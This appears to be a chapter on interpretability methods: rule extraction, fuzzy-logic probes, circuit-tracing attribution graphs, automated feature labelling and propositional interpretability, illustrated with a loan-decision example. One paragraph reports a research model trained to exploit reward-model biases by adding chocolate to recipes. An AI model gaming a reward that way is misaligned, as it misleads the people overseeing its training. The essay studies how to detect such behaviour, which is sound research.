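Finally, some machine concepts may differ from human ones only in precision. Suppose the lender's model treats income as irregular when monthly pay varies by more than 18%, while a loan officer might draw the line at 25%. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would reply that a separate word stops people from assuming the two concepts match. But an applicant whose pay varies by 20% needs to know the threshold, and "irregular income, meaning a variation of more than 18%" states the threshold in words she already knows.

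## From a list of concepts to the reason for a decision

Suppose a translation of a language model's activations lists the active concepts perfectly: "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "Austin". That list is still consistent with several explanations of why the model answered "Austin". The model may have used "Dallas" to get "Texas", then used "Texas" and "capital" to get "Austin". It may have got "Austin" directly from "Dallas" and "capital", with "Texas" active only because Texas is often mentioned with Dallas. Or "Austin" may have become active first and then activated "Texas".

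To turn a list of concepts into a reason, someone has to add how the concepts relate (Dallas is in Texas, and the question asks for that state's capital) and how each affected the output. The reason also depends on which other answer the listener has in mind. The concept "capital" explains why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Texas", but the listener needs the concept "Texas" to understand why it didn't answer "Sacramento". Researchers add this information as logical rules, as graphs of what influenced what, or as statements that attribute beliefs and desires to the model.

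### Extracting a rule

The rule "refuse if the debts are high and the job is new" links two concepts to a decision. It also implies that the same applicant would get the loan if the job were older. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviews 273 studies that used symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extracted symbols from trained networks, 71 added symbolic knowledge during training, and 123 built systems that combine networks with symbolic reasoning. Rules and decision trees were the most common kind of explanation. Extraction has levelled off since 2020, while the other two approaches have grown.

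A simple way to extract a rule is to run the network on many inputs, note which concepts are present in each, and search for a short rule that gives the same answers. Suppose our lender does this with 1,000 applications:

| Debts | Income | Applications | Refused by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Regular | 500 | 10 |
| Low | Irregular | 200 | 60 |
| High | Regular | 200 | 110 |
| High | Irregular | 100 | 95 |

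The rule "refuse if the debts are high" agrees with the network on 490 + 140 + 110 + 95 = 835 applications, or 83.5%. No other rule about these two concepts can agree more often, because any such rule has to give every application in the same row the same decision, and this one already matches the network's majority decision in each row.

The lender then adds a third concept, "new job". Of the 200 applicants with high debts and regular income, 105 started their job within the past year. The network refused 100 of those 105 but only 10 of the other 95. The rule "refuse if the debts are high and either the income is irregular or the job is new" therefore agrees with the network on 910 applications, or 91%.

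That is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that approved everyone would agree with the network on 72.5% of applications. The new rule also covers only 195 of the network's 275 refusals, leaving the other 80 unexplained. It does cover our applicant, who has high debts and started her job seven months ago. It predicts that the network would approve her if she had been there for over a year, and the lender can check this by changing her start date and running the application again.

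Agreement shows only that the rule and the network give the same answers. If young applicants tend to have new jobs, the network may be using age instead. A rule also suggests that the network first recognizes the concepts and then combines them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives reason to doubt this order for a network that classifies scenes. One method explained "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door". When the researchers trained classifiers for these concepts, all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so the network may well recognize bathrooms without first recognizing toilets.

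The explanation also depends on the collection of pictures used. For the same network, the concepts that best predicted the answer "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with one collection, but were "plaything" and "road" with another. Stan and colleagues found that studies evaluate symbolic explanations in many ways, so a figure such as 91% means little unless the researchers also report the collection and the baseline.

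### Asking and correcting a network in logic

People can also use rules to query a network. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) trained linear probes for concepts such as "striped" and "member of the horse family" on the activations of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Each probe outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and they combined these degrees using a version of logic that allows for partial truth.

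One common version multiplies the values for "and", and computes "if A then B" as 1 − A + A × B. If a picture scores 0.9 for the horse family and 0.8 for stripes, A is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. B is the network's score for "zebra". If B is 0.95, the statement "if it is a striped member of the horse family, it is a zebra" has a truth value of 0.96. If B is only 0.1, the truth value falls to 0.35.

Over 3,000 pictures, this statement had a combined truth value of 0.98. That is a kind of average and doesn't mean that the rule and the network agreed on 98% of the pictures. A picture of a car makes the statement true because it shows no striped horse. The score is therefore informative only if the collection has enough pictures that could prove the rule wrong.

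The researchers then showed the network a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with brown stripes. The network classified it as a zebra, as the rule predicts. To change this, they added colour probes and a new rule that striped members of the horse family are not zebras unless they are black and white. Five rounds of retraining with the new rule as an extra goal raised the rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94, and the quagga's score for "zebra" was then 0.08. The probes still recognized the quagga as a striped member of the horse family, with a score of 0.97, so the network had not lost those concepts. But the test covers only one rule and one unusual animal, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez don't report whether the network became worse at recognizing anything else.

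In a later article, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez call logic a "lingua franca" between people and networks. In their lending example, a rule requires a network to predict equal default rates, on average, for comparable members of two groups. In tests on income, credit risk and reoffending, networks trained with such rules met the standard measures of fairness and predicted about as well as before. Unlike most explanations, a logical rule lets people correct what they find. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez accept that logic can only approximate how concepts interact in a network, and someone still has to choose the concepts.

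### Tracing what led to what

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others, and to the answer, for one particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a substitute for part of the target model. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
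2. They run the prompt, keep the original model's attention patterns, and add "error nodes" for whatever the substitute gets wrong.
3. For each pair of active features, they multiply the earlier one's value by the strength of its connection to the later one. If "Dallas" has a value of 2 and its connection to "Texas" has a strength of 0.6, it contributes 1.2. If everything else contributes 0.3, "Dallas" supplies 80% of the total.
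4. A program removes the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
5. People label the remaining features and group similar ones.
6. They change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to the question about Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital, and both paths lead to "Austin". A direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model computed the answer in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time.

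Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. The researchers made the model answer "Sacramento" by swapping in California features from the same question about Oakland. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the rest of the computation.

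A graph can also correct a plausible explanation of a model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that, like the audited version of Haiku, had learned to put chocolate in recipes to exploit the biases of reward models. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for reward-model bias contributed only weakly to this answer, and several stronger paths ran from ordinary recipe features straight to "chocolate". The model had apparently also learned to mention chocolate whenever the subject was cooking. The obvious explanation, that it was trying to please a reward model, was still partly right, because pushing the bias features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables".

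### Errors from the substitute model

The graph describes an imperfect substitute for the original model. For Haiku, the substitute's reconstruction error was 21.7%. The substitute for a smaller 18-layer model had a lower error, about 11.5%, but still chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those on which the original was very confident. The error nodes make the substitute match the original exactly on the prompt under study, but nobody can tell what these nodes stand for or what caused them. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters of a harmful request, error nodes took up nearly all of the graph at those words, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

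Even when the substitute model gives the same output as the real model, it may not take the same steps. The researchers made the same small changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The substitute can also skip steps, because each of its features can write to all later layers. A chain of seven "Copenhagen" features in a layer-by-layer version became a single step. If "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" strengthen each other back and forth in the real model, the graph doesn't show it.

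The method also does not explain attention. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for the text after "(B)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in attention.

The Dallas result is stronger than these errors might suggest, because the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku itself. Šekrst and Geld point out that this makes the test partly independent of the substitute, though the features the researchers changed still belong to it. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successful cases. So although the Dallas graph is good evidence about one question, it is weak evidence that the method would work on a long loan application.

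### Having a program describe the graph

Grouping and labelling features by hand takes hours per prompt. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps for Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of a substitute's features. For each neuron, the program calculates which input words made it active and which possible answers it made more or less likely. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. Language models describe each group and score the descriptions, much as they do for single neurons.

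The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question. For descriptions of which words activated a group, the average correlation between predicted and real values was 0.77 for the program and 0.78 for the expert. For descriptions of a group's effects on the answer, it was 0.81 for the program and 0.65 for the expert. The program had an advantage, since it could submit the best of 20 attempts, and a language model did the scoring.

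They then let the program do every step, from tracing to labelling, and switched off its groups one at a time. Normally the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| Group switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1% |
| "not southern capitals" | "Austin" 98.4% |

The first result explains why the answer was Austin rather than Texas, and the second helps explain why it was Austin rather than a place in another state. Switching off most of the other groups made little difference, which may mean that they mattered little or that other groups could take over their role.

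### Believed, wanted or merely mentioned

Suppose a graph for the lender's model shows that "this applicant will miss payments" was active before the refusal. That doesn't establish that the model believed she would miss payments. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes between concepts, propositions and attitudes. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false. An attitude is what the system does with a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. In Chalmers's lending example, a system might believe that members of some group are often denied loans, or have that as its goal.

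To turn concepts into propositions, we have to find out which concepts belong together. If Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru, a list of the four names doesn't show who lives where. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that uses one probe for people and another for countries. A third probe can match each person to a country because the model gives their vectors similar values in one part of the space. The method then produces statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). It covers only the kinds of statement that someone has trained probes for.

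The model's attitude toward a proposition is harder to identify. The lender's model might represent "she will miss payments" because it predicts this from her bank statements, because an employee asked what would happen if she did, or because a letter in her file quotes a former landlord who said so. A probe for the proposition could give the same high value in all three cases.

The difference is in what the model does next. A prediction should lower her loan score. A supposition should affect only the answer to the employee's question, and a quotation might affect only a summary of the letter. If the model *wanted* her to miss payments, perhaps because someone had trained it to maximize late fees, it might approve the loan. Chalmers's rough criterion is that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. To support a claim about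 an attitude, a researcher therefore has to change the vector in several situations and check for a different pattern of effects in each.

Chalmers describes a case that comes fairly close. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activation for one square from black to white, the network's moves fitted the changed board. Representing a tile is of little use to such a network except as part of the current position. A language model also processes fiction, quotations and instructions, so a similar result has more possible explanations. In the experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured even numbers until researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of its activations. Šekrst and Geld note that the state the researchers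 changed could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs, since all three would respond to the change in the same way.

Edits to stored facts show how narrow a model's supposed belief can be. Researchers have edited a model so that its output places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even includes advice to fly there to see it. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", though we would expect a person who believed the tower was in Rome to do so.

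Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", which would record a system's most important attitudes over time. For our lender, it might contain the judgement "she will miss a payment" with a probability of 0.7, the goal "avoid loans that lose money" and the action "refuse". A fuller version would link each entry to the earlier ones that led to it, which would come close to the explanation the applicant wants. No method can yet produce such a log reliably, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Building one doesn't require settling whether networks have minds, because Chalmers also counts simpler states as attitudes, such as those of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

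### How many concepts a reader can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people can use explanations made of concepts. They recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw ten pictures and had to say which of four scenes a network had recognized in each. Some got a list of concepts and ticked the ones they could see, while a computer added up the score for each scene. Others got ten example pictures per scene.

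| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts in the picture that people found | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 72% | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 57% | 64% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so all four explanations helped. But people scored barely higher with the concepts than with the examples, and individual scores varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers used only pictures where the correct concepts lead to the network's answer, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The computer did the arithmetic, so people lost points only by overlooking things in the pictures.

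Participants were asked how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, given that explanations with more concepts were correct more often. Of these, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. In many earlier studies, explanations drew on hundreds of concepts. Developers looking for a fault might accept more concepts than these participants did.

The Sokoban players who did much better with words than with heat maps read only one missing condition, for the move they had just tried. This suggests that choosing the one concept that matters may help readers more than a longer vocabulary, although the tasks were too different to compare directly. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants, so evidence of this kind is still limited.

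### Shorter explanations leave out more

Ameisen and colleagues measured what a graph loses when it gets shorter. Their completeness score estimates how much of the input to a graph's important nodes comes from features that are still in it. A node is one feature at one token. For a prompt about an acronym, the results were:

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
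| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Only the smallest of these graphs stays within the limit of 32 concepts that most participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study would accept, and it leaves out over 40% of that input. Even the largest graph is incomplete because of the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a model's mechanisms can apparently "only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

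Grouping features helps, because a reader can take in "Texas" as one item even if it stands for a dozen features. Knowing the listener's question also helps. If the applicant asks why she was refused when her brother was approved, the lender can leave out everything that was the same for both. The lender can also give her one sentence and keep the full graph for an auditor.

The usual way to shorten a graph is to drop whatever had the least influence, but this can remove something important. Suppose a woman's debts account for 60% of the difference between her score and her brother's, her new job for 37% and her nationality for 3%. A program that keeps only the largest influences would leave out her nationality, which may be the factor she has the strongest legal reason to know about.
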